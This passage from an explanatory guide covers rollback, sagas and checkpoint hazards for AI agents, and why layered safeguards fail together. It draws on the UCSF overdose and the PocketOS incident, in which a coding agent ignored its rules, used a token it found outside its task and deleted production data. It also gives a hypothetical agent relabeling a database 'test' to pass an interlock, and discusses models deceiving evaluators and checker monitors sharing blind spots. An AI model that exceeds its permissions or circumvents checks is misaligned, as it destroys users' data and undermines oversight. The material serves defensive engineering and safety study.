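A saved copy may be needed even when the database has its own undo command. Waghmare and Sufi tested one with a tool that updates records in SQLite, a small database program. The tool had made each update permanent before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. The researchers could restore the records only because they had saved the old values.

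### Batches and external stops

The bookshop's harness could close the accounts in batches of 50 and pause after each one. Customers still use about 15% of the accounts, so each batch would wrongly close seven or eight. If a complaint led the shop to stop after the third batch, about 22 customers would have lost access instead of 300.

The pause between batches must be long enough for harm to become visible. At one batch a minute, the agent would finish in 40 minutes, probably before anyone had complained. The harness could also check for signs of trouble after each batch, such as customers trying to log in to closed accounts. Batching can't limit the damage from a single large action, such as deleting the whole customer database.

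When something goes wrong, a person needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent reading a message, as Yue's attempts from her phone did. An external stop has four parts:

1. Withdraw the agent's credentials, so that outside systems reject new calls.
2. End its process, along with any agents it has started.
3. Cancel everything waiting in the queue.
4. Look for jobs that outside systems have already accepted and are still running.

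Ending an agent's process is not enough to stop its work, because a scheduler may restart the process or a second agent may continue the work. In the Amazon system that Eisenach and colleagues describe, retiring an agent deletes the record of its permissions, so nothing can run under its name again. The system also retires the agents below the retired agent, starting with its most distant descendants. Some services accept an existing login until it expires, so a developer should test how long an agent can keep acting after it is stopped.

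### Transactions and sagas

Stopping an agent halfway can leave the work in a bad state. The bookshop might have closed 150 accounts but emailed only 100 of the owners. Databases solve this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. The database treats the changes as provisional until the program commits them, and discards them if the program aborts.

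Agents rarely work within one database. A single task may edit files, insert database records and call a web service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes rolling back such a mix of changes as an open problem and proposes attaching one identifier to everything a task touches. The harness could then find each change and reverse it, using a saved copy where one exists and a compensating action where it doesn't. Researchers have given recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

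The idea of compensation comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted long tasks to release each resource as they went, instead of locking everything until the end. They defined a saga as a long transaction that a program can split into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

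or, if the saga stops after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent is booking a trip to Berlin and Cologne, and the third booking fails.

| Order | Step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T₁: book the flight to Berlin | Booked for $900 |
| 2 | T₂: book the Berlin hotel | Booked |
| 3 | T₃: book the train to Cologne | Fails because the train is full |
| 4 | C₂: cancel the hotel | Cancelled free of charge |
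| 5 | C₁: cancel the flight | Cancelled for a $100 fee |

T₃ booked nothing, so it needs no compensation. The traveler has no half-finished trip but has paid a $100 fee. The agent could have avoided the fee by checking that everything was available before booking anything, or by booking the flight last.

A compensating transaction has to reverse the agent's change while keeping the changes other people have made since. Suppose the flight had 80 reservations before the agent booked and 81 after, and then three other people booked. C₁ has to subtract one from 84, because writing back the old count of 80 would erase those three people's seats. Other people can also see and act on the unfinished trip. Someone who found the hotel full may already have booked elsewhere, and cancelling the agent's room won't bring that customer back.

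Compensation can fail too, for example because the cancellation deadline has passed or the code has a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second method ready or calling in a person, which they admit is inelegant but practical. A harness should give that person a list of the steps that still need compensation.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language model agents. The system pairs each booking with its cancellation and stores the details needed to cancel, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines, outside the model's context. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can cancel and replan only the affected part of a trip.

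The separate storage addresses a weakness seen in testing. When Claude 3.7 had to replan a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, it left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, although the instructions ruled out both. But the tests used planning problems and models from early 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well automatic cancellation works with real airlines.

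Sagas release every step as it happens, and Cordon holds everything outgoing until the end. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its system holds effects that can wait, compensates for reversible ones if the task fails, and releases irreversible ones only once no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This depends on classifying each effect correctly.

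### Undoing failed repairs

STRATUS shows how an agent can use undo to try again. Each attempt to repair a cloud service follows four steps:

1. Record the current state, and lock out other agents that could change it.
2. Run up to 20 commands.
3. Calculate how severe the problem is now, from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. Keep the changes if the severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise, undo them in reverse order.

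For instance, if an agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, STRATUS would restore the earlier state, which returns severity to 15. It does not run commands that it cannot undo.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems. A version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three, and a version with only one attempt solved two. The sample is small and the model is old, but Chen and colleagues' explanation is convincing. A failed repair makes the system worse, so the next attempt starts from a harder problem. Their results on a second set of problems are less useful because in eight of them STRATUS removed the artificial fault by restarting parts of the system, which might not fix a real fault.

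The researchers also prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, provided that undo works perfectly and only one agent makes changes at a time. But customers still experience the rise from 15 to 30, even though the other agents don't see it. The measure also counts only visible trouble, so a repair that deleted customer records without setting off an alert would pass.

### Payments an agent has forgotten

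After a harness rewinds an agent, the agent may repeat an outside action that it no longer remembers. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead to a double payment. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank sends the money. The agent then crashes, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint (a saved state) from before the payment. The agent doesn't remember paying, so it pays again with a new reference number. Bob has now received $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

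In the researchers' tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of ten runs without one. They also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice.

A unique key for each payment, like the idempotency key in the refund example, prevents this if the bank supports it. The bank stores the key with the result of the first request. When another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before the harness has recorded the payment, it can safely resend the request with the same key, without knowing whether the first one succeeded.

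Bob's bank checked for repeated reference numbers, but the check failed because the model wrote a new number after the restore. A developer can't rely on a model to produce the same number twice, because rounding in the chips can change its output even with its randomness turned off. The harness should create the reference number, store it outside the checkpoint, and attach it to every attempt at the same payment.

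The hard part is recognizing which attempts belong to the same payment. A key based on the recipient and amount would block a second $500 payment that the user owes Bob. A key based on the debt, such as "invoice 7120, first installment," avoids this. If there is no invoice, the harness can number each user instruction and use that number as the key. A bank should also reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

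For services without such keys, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which records every irreversible call in a log kept outside the agent. After a restore, a model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent receives the earlier result and the new call does not run. If the recipient or amount has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until someone confirms that it is a new action. The researchers have tested the attacks but not this defense, and the model that compares calls could make mistakes.

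Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, the agent deletes it, and an employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent still holds the approval and could use it to delete Bob's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval this way succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but the server rejected them when it kept its own record of used approvals.

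### Restoring old copies over new work

Suppose the bookshop's agent makes an error in a shared policy document:

- **10:00** The harness saves a copy of the document.
- **10:01** The agent changes the refund period from 30 days to 3.
- **10:20** A colleague adds the holiday opening hours in another paragraph.
- **10:45** The manager notices the refund error and restores the 10:00 copy.

The refund period is correct again, but the opening hours are gone. A test that compared the document with the backup would not detect this loss.

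Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file in this situation. They tried each method on four versions of a text file in four scenarios, which gave 48 observations. For each combination of method and scenario, all four versions gave the same result.

| After the agent's edit | Always restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
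| Nobody edits the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Only the agent's edit removed |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |
| The harness had failed to save a copy | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. When the two overlap, it leaves the file for a person to sort out. But it can't detect changes that depend on each other. For example, if the colleague had written "you have only 3 days to return gifts" in another paragraph, the merge would fix the refund period but leave that sentence unchanged.

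The tests involved one writer at a time, so they don't show what happens if a colleague is typing during the recovery. Several agents working together create the same risk. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that the undo function in Cursor, a coding tool, also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

#### Git

Git, the version-control program most developers use, stores work as a series of commits. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo an agent's commit, a "soft reset" that moves the project's history back but keeps the files, and found that it worked for ordinary commits.

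Restoration failed when the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two branches of work. The files and history returned, but the markers showing a merge in progress did not. If the developer then committed again, Git would not record that the work came from two branches. The researchers had originally classed this tool as fully restorable.

The undo also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. "Go back one commit" then removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

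#### SQLite

Undoing the creation of a SQLite table usually means deleting it. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count, and that empty table stays after the deletion. It is probably harmless, but the database is not exactly as it was.

A more serious problem arose when someone added a row to the new table before the researchers deleted the table. Deleting the table also deleted the row, even though the database then matched its original state. A conditional undo worked better for changes to existing records. It restored the old value only if the record still contained the agent's value, so it never overwrote a later correction.

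The researchers ran each of these Git and SQLite scenarios with only two sets of text and chose them to expose weaknesses, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in practice.

### Rehearsing recovery

An agent that has just made a mistake is a poor choice to repair it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent moved the files as if the folder existed, losing them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the changes, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. Vanlightly suggests that recovery may have to rely on systems outside the agent.

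A company should therefore test its recovery before it relies on it:

1. List what the recovery must bring back, including permissions and settings as well as data.
2. Store the backups in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and make them read-only until they expire. The company PocketOS lost its backups in an incident with an agent.
3. In a test system, make a realistic mistake, such as closing 300 active accounts.
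4. Let other people keep working in that system for a few hours.
5. Ask someone who did not design the backups to repair the damage from written instructions, without the agent's help.
6. Check that the mistake is gone, that the later work is still there, and that nothing unexpected remains.
7. Record how long the repair took and how much data it lost.

Steps 4 and 6 are easy to leave out, but without them a rehearsal can't detect the problem with the opening hours. The company should repeat the rehearsal whenever it gives the agent a new tool or changes where it stores data.

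The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more data is lost by restoring a backup. Suppose the bookshop backs up its orders every six hours and receives 40 orders an hour. An agent corrupts the database, and the staff notice two hours later. On average, the last good backup was made three hours before the mistake, so restoring it loses five hours of orders, or 200. In the worst case, it loses eight hours of orders, or 320. If the shop has to close for another three hours for repairs, 120 more customers cannot order. Hourly backups would reduce the average loss to 100 orders. A separate log of incoming orders that the shop could replay might reduce it to almost none.

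### Harms that recovery cannot reach

Reopening the 300 accounts would give customers their e-books back. But someone who read the email and bought the same books elsewhere has still spent the money. The shop can offer compensation, though it first has to find out who was affected.

Disclosure is harder to repair. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the company can prevent most of the harm by changing the password, but it has no similar remedy if the agent emails a patient's diagnosis.

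Treatment that a patient has already received also cannot be undone, as in the earlier example of the raised maximum dose. Doctors may be able to limit the injury with an antidote or close monitoring, but only if someone tells them about the error. The recovery plan should therefore include finding and warning everyone who may have relied on the wrong information.

The agent may keep acting on the mistake. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that stores a false lookup result saying order 841 qualifies for a refund. Correcting the lookup does not correct the customer summary the agent wrote from it, or recover the refund. The MemTX system records the source of each stored belief. When someone withdraws a belief, the system also withdraws the beliefs derived from it, sets aside summaries for rebuilding, and lists the actions that need compensation or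 can't be reversed. It can't find connections the agent never recorded, and it doesn't account for actions that become harder to reverse over time, such as a refund that the company can cancel only before it settles.

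## Why safeguards fail together

If a company keeps its database and its backups in one account, anyone with the key to that account can delete both. When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such a failure can let an error through a long series of checks, each of which seemed able to stop it. One well-documented case happened in a hospital in 2013, and another at a small software company in April 2026.

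### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

A children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, in a single dose. He was there for a colonoscopy and normally took one tablet twice a day. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, interviewed the people involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* and describes the case in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

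According to Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist told the doctor to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The original order was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the software kept that unit. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 mg per kilogram. The total came to 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets, so the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kilograms. An alert appeared, but the doctor dismissed it.

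The pharmacist who handled the new order dismissed an alert too. Four pharmacists were working in a space that Wachter compares to a Winnebago motorhome, and alerts were also coming up on the other drugs. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the software could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy, so the warning about a 39-fold overdose did not stand out.

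In earlier years, a technician would then have poured the tablets from a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. By 2013, a $7 million robot did this job at the hospital, and it packed all the tablets.

The last person in the chain was a nurse who had been at the hospital for ten months and was working on an unfamiliar floor that day. She thought the dose was strange. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. She also knew the order had already passed a doctor and a pharmacist. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system indicated that she needed 38 more.

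The boy swallowed them all. Hours later, he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care.

### What the scan confirmed

Wachter writes that the barcode's job at this stage is "to defend the order." The scanner compares the tablets in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer, so it would have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient. But it had no information about how much Septra a 38-kilogram boy needs. Once the order was wrong, a correct scan could only confirm that the tablets matched it. The robot worked from the same order.

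Only the two alerts and the nurse's own doubts concerned the dose itself. The alerts depended on people who saw far too many of them. Physicians got 30,000 to 40,000 a month, Wachter told WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*. The nurse's doubts might have been enough, but the scan reassured her. Some reports, including Seegert's, say that she also ignored an alert. In Wachter's account, the technology did something worse by reassuring the one person who had noticed the problem.

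Another check would have helped if it had used information from outside the order. The boy's usual dose was known to be one tablet twice a day, and software that compared the new order with that dose would have found a 39-fold difference. A fixed maximum dose that the doctor and pharmacist could not dismiss would also have worked, because it would not have depended on either person's attention.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

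PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to fix the mismatch.

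Written instructions should have stopped it there. Crane says that Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules both covered destructive actions. He counts them as two safeguards that failed simultaneously, but they were closer to one, because the same model had to read and follow both, and whatever led it to disregard one set of rules was likely to make it disregard the other.

The separation between staging and production did not help either, because nothing outside the model kept a staging task from reaching the volume, which held production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of its reasons.

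The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. The token had full authority over Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service.

Railway's dashboard asked people to confirm volume deletions and held the data for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation. The call took nine seconds. It seems to have deleted the backups too, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

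By Saturday morning, drivers were arriving to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. These records were incomplete and awkward to use, but they had survived because they were stored in other systems.

### What the provider said and changed

Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points.

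Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. The easiest route produced a token for the whole account. Either way, a token created for editing domains could also delete a database.

Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps disaster copies offsite for every customer and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. If so, the data was better protected than Crane believed. But Crane could not see or restore those copies himself. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether recovery was possible, which is a long time for a business with customers at the counter to be without a usable backup.

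Railway changed the API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours and can be undone, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. An agent with a broad token could still take a service offline. Railway promised to reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. Crane had also asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools. He writes that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but this is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. The PocketOS agent found a token on the computer, and an agent with the recommended connection could do the same.

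Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer reported on the company's support forum that they had deleted their production data through the API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Their database had two volumes attached, and they had tried to fix the conflict by deleting one, but picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. The forum software later marked the thread as solved. The post doesn't mention an agent, so the lack of this safeguard in the API was already dangerous for people.

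### Six shared causes

Safeguards can fail together when they rely on the same wrong input. At UCSF, the robot and the scanner both relied on the order. AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty mistake* describes a similar error, in which a 17-month-old's record gave a weight of 25 kilograms, about double the real one. The child was prescribed a double dose, and the pharmacy had probably received the same wrong weight, so checking the dose against it would have found nothing. The mother noticed because she knew the child and didn't rely on the record. An agent can cause the same problem by copying the wrong customer number into a summary that both the checking model and the confirmation screen use.

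PocketOS's token worked on production as well as on domains, and the same token let its holder bypass every safeguard in the dashboard. Adding more safeguards to the dashboard would have made no difference.

One command removed the database and the customer's access to its backups. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about where all the copies were, but even backups in separate buildings can fail together if one deletion erases the records needed to find them.

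Sometimes the information needed to catch an error is available, but each check overlooks it for the same reason. The nurse wondered whether the order was part of a research program, and the host of the Lean Blog interview recalls that the pharmacist had also assumed somebody was testing a new protocol. At a research hospital, that could plausibly explain almost any odd order. Agents and their checkers can share assumptions too. In tests by Yang and colleagues, both usually treated an action as allowed unless somebody had stated a limit against it.

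The staff in the crowded pharmacy and the busy head nurse were both short of attention. With agents, one employee may answer approval prompts, read notifications and watch the queue of outgoing emails. When that employee has too much work, all three safeguards get worse at once.

**Relaxing because other layers exist.** The nurse trusted the order partly because two professionals had approved it. That was reasonable, since most orders that reach a nurse are correct, but both professionals had dismissed the alerts. Railway's chief executive seems to have felt similarly safe. His first reply to Crane was "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this."

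Developers can look for most of these causes before an accident.

| Shared cause | Sign that reveals it | Change that separates the layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same wrong input | In a test, one altered field passes every check | Give at least one check its own source, such as a new measurement or the user's original message |
| Same credential | One token can reach production, its backups and the settings that protect them | Issue a separate credential for each, and keep the powerful ones off the agent's computer |
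| Same storage | Deleting a test volume also removes its backups, or the means of finding them | Keep a copy with another provider, or in an account that the first cannot control |
| Same blind spot | Two checks miss the same planted errors | Add a check of a different kind, such as a fixed maximum |
| Same workload | Misses cluster in busy hours | Give reviews to different people, and hold actions when the queue is long |
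| Relaxing | Reviewers defend an approval by pointing to another check, or spend less time after a new layer arrives | Tell each reviewer what nobody else checks, and test each layer alone |

Separate sources will sometimes differ for harmless reasons. A child may have gained weight since the last visit, or a customer may have changed the company's name. Someone has to look into each difference, so it makes sense to start by comparing sources only for the few actions that could do the most damage.

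The last cause is partly cultural. Wachter recommends that anyone in a hospital be able to halt a process they doubt without penalty. The UCSF nurse did not feel she had permission to do so, and she did not want to look foolish.

### When one nurse checks another

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer alone and then compares it with the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse has already shared information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "This is 5 milligrams, right?"

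In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
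| How nurses checked | 92.5% primed, 1.0% independent, 6.5% incomplete or not at all | 26% double-checked |
| Odds of an error with a double-check | 11% lower (from 35% lower to 21% higher) | 29% lower (from 5% to 46% lower) |
| Odds of a more severe error | 14% lower (from 35% lower to 15% higher) | 25% lower (from 1% to 43% lower) |

Nurses nearly always did the mandatory check, but only 36 of the 3,563 doses were checked independently. The study found no clear benefit from mandatory checks, although the wide interval is also consistent with a moderate benefit. Double-checking took an average of 6.4 minutes per dose, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

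The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work. Independence also can't easily explain why optional checks did better, because nurses did an independent check in only 1.7% of the optional cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors. Perhaps nurses asked for a second opinion when something bothered them, and both nurses then paid attention. The drugs with optional checks were also different, including creams, vitamins and inhaled medicines, and the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful anyway.

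A study in a pediatric intensive care unit compared independent double-checks with single checks. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the double-checks did not reduce medication errors, deaths or time in hospital, and they took 9.7 minutes instead of 1.94. But the error count came from reports, which miss most mistakes. By the end of the study, 94% of the nurses favored single checks, up from 59%.

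The wider evidence for double-checking is thin. Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies for their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the shortage of good studies was no reason to abandon the practice. Supporters want fewer, better checks. ECRI admits in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* that hospitals often add a double-check as a quick fix when the system needs deeper repair.

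Even when two people check, the second may defer to a senior colleague, assume the other has looked properly, or stop as soon as the first details seem right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that proper checks were less likely when nurses were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, or had no second nurse available. They also point out that a recorded second signature doesn't prove the check was independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

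Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) raises a further objection, using the example of a nurse who took the wrong vial. The second nurse was on the same unit and shift, had the same workload, and looked at the same vial, so even without priming, whatever misled the first nurse could mislead the second.

### When a checking model reads the agent's reasons

If a checking model reads "I confirmed that these branches are unused" before it judges a deletion, it may consider only evidence that supports the agent's claim. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its checker for this reason, while OpenAI lets its checker read the visible ones.

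The nursing studies suggest that a company should not treat the number of completed reviews as evidence of safety, because a log of 3,296 primed checks looks almost the same as a log of 3,296 independent ones. The studies don't prove that a primed model will fail, since a model has no senior colleague to offend and does not hurry at the end of a shift. But an agent can write three paragraphs defending every call, which a nurse rarely does for a dose.

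Even when the agent's reasons are hidden, the checker still sees its answer in the proposed call. A stricter design would have the checker work out its own answer without seeing the call. For a refund, it could read the customer's message and the account records, then write down who should receive how much. The harness would then compare this with the agent's call. If the checker wrote $40 and the agent proposed $40,000, the harness would detect the mismatch without anyone having to find the payment suspicious.

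Comparing the second model's answer with the agent's works best when there is one right answer. Two good programmers will fix the same bug in different ways, so a strict comparison would block nearly every fix. The second model could instead predict which files and servers the task should affect, and the harness could block any action that affects anything else. In either case, the second model adds cost and delay, and it will reach the same wrong answer as the agent if the account records are wrong.

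### Barcodes without the patient

The copied wristbands mentioned earlier also make a check lose its independence. The nurse is supposed to compare the order on the computer with the wristband on the patient's arm. With a copy, both pieces of information come from the hospital's records, so they will match even if the nurse then walks into the wrong room.

*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites a study by Koppel and colleagues that documented 15 kinds of workaround with 31 causes. Some staff attached patients' barcodes to computer carts, and others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them on one cart. More recently, *I know I shouldn't but …* describes nurses who memorized patients' details or used bed numbers to identify them.

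Most of these nurses were probably trying to get necessary drugs to patients on time. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists missing or unusable barcodes on wristbands and drug packages among the obstacles, along with equipment that doesn't suit how nurses work. A hospital that only forbids copying barcodes leaves those obstacles in place. Wristbands that scan reliably and scanners that reach the bed would remove much of the reason for copying.

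An agent can create the same kind of false match. Suppose an interlock allows deletions only in a database labeled "test," and the agent has permission to edit labels. If the agent labels the production database "test" while trying to clear an error, the interlock will allow deletions there. The label should come from a system that the agent cannot change, just as the wristband should be on the patient.

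### The case against the Swiss cheese model

One objection to the Swiss cheese model is that it encourages people to count safeguards, as if protection were a matter of quantity. The UCSF overdose passed at least five, counting the doctor, pharmacist, robot, scanner and nurse. That count doesn't show that the robot and the scanner had the same weakness, or that people had stopped paying attention to the two alerts for the same reason.

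Real layers also affect each other. Wachter, quoted by Seegert, said that technology was supposed to plug the holes but that "it's making new holes." At UCSF, the robot replaced a technician who might have noticed the pile of tablets, and the scan overcame the nurse's doubts. The unit error itself happened while the doctor was making a correction the pharmacist had requested.

Railway's 48-hour hold caused a smaller problem of this kind. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, saw that the volumes were still listed and complained that deletions were failing. The volumes were only waiting for the 48 hours to pass, but the customer had meanwhile run the same deletions repeatedly. This seems to have done no harm, but an agent that read the list the same way might look for a more forceful way to delete the volumes. The API could prevent the confusion by returning the time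 when the data will be deleted.

Wachter still uses the model and calls the overdose "classic Swiss cheese." Reason's own version allows more for shared causes than the usual drawing does. A latent condition such as understaffing can open holes in several slices, because the same shortage affects everyone on the ward. On this reading, the model doesn't require the holes to move independently, and the mistake is to assume that they do.

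Wachter thinks the added technology is worthwhile despite the new errors it causes. In AHRQ PSNet's *New insights safety and health IT*, he says he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerized orders or barcodes. He mentions a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology, which he considers an underestimate. That figure doesn't show whether technology reduces errors overall, because it leaves out the errors that technology prevented. The large drop in medication errors after hospitals adopted order-entry software better supports his view.

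The Swiss cheese model explains well why most single mistakes do no harm, but it is a poor guide to which safeguard to add next. At PocketOS, a third set of written rules would have counted as another slice, but the agent would probably have ignored it too.

### Shared failures in AI safety methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) start from the Swiss cheese model and ask which safety methods would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven methods for making AI systems safe, mostly ways of training them, and seven conditions under which a method might fail. For example, a model might pretend to share its developers' goals, or a task might be no easier to evaluate than to perform. They judge whether each method would still provide safety under each condition.

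Three methods that are easy to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another replaces some or all of those ratings with an AI system's, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three rely on feedback about the model's outputs, so a model that deceives the evaluator could defeat them all. Using them together may therefore add much less safety than using three independent methods would.

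Dung and Mai suggest combining two methods with different weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai write that the combination would prevent almost all the failures they consider. However, their table lists six of the seven methods, including these two, as vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

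Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and they tested none of the combinations. Their marks of "fails" or "does not fail" don't measure how often two methods fail on the same occasion. They also study how models are trained, whereas a gate acts after a model has made its choice.

A developer can still use the grid by listing the safeguards down the side and possible failures across the top, then marking every safeguard that each failure would defeat. At PocketOS, the column for "agent finds a token for the whole account" would have had marks for the separation of staging from production, the dashboard's confirmation, the 48-hour hold and the backups that Crane could reach.

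## Measuring what several safeguards are worth together

A grid can show which safeguards might fail together, but not how often they do, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to add another gate. Suppose two gates check an agent's refunds, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. The share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero, if each gate catches everything the other misses, to 10%, if they miss the same refunds. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but that assumes the gates' misses are independent.

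### The multiplication rule

For two gates with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the multiplication rule is

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂

The rule holds only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one gate does not change the chance of a miss by the other. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, uses the term positive dependence for cases where one failure makes the other more likely. The product is then too low. A version that needs no assumption is

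share missed by both = m₁ × (share of the first gate's misses that the second also misses)

If the second gate misses half of the refunds that the first missed, 5% get past both, which is five times the prediction.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Dividing the observed rate at which both fail by the product of their individual failure rates gives a ratio that is 1 if the failures are independent and higher if the two tend to fail together. Ghanem points out that independence is a property of a pair. A checking model may be independent of one agent but make the same mistakes as another, so a developer who switches the agent to a new model should test the checker again.

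### The beta factor

Engineers have long dealt with this problem in machinery. Rausand gives the example of two sensors that measure pressure through the same opening. Each can break on its own, but solids that plug the opening will disable both. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes like this one. If each component fails with probability Q, then

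chance that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For two gates that each miss 10% of harmful actions, a β of 10% raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.8%. For two gates that each miss only 1%, the same β raises it from 0.01% to 0.11%, about an elevenfold increase. Shared causes therefore increase the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual gates are better.

Double failures of industrial equipment are often too rare to count, so engineers commonly estimate β from a checklist about the equipment's design and maintenance. Agent developers can usually count double failures directly, because running thousands of test actions through two automatic gates costs little.

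### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail independently. The classic test of whether they do is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

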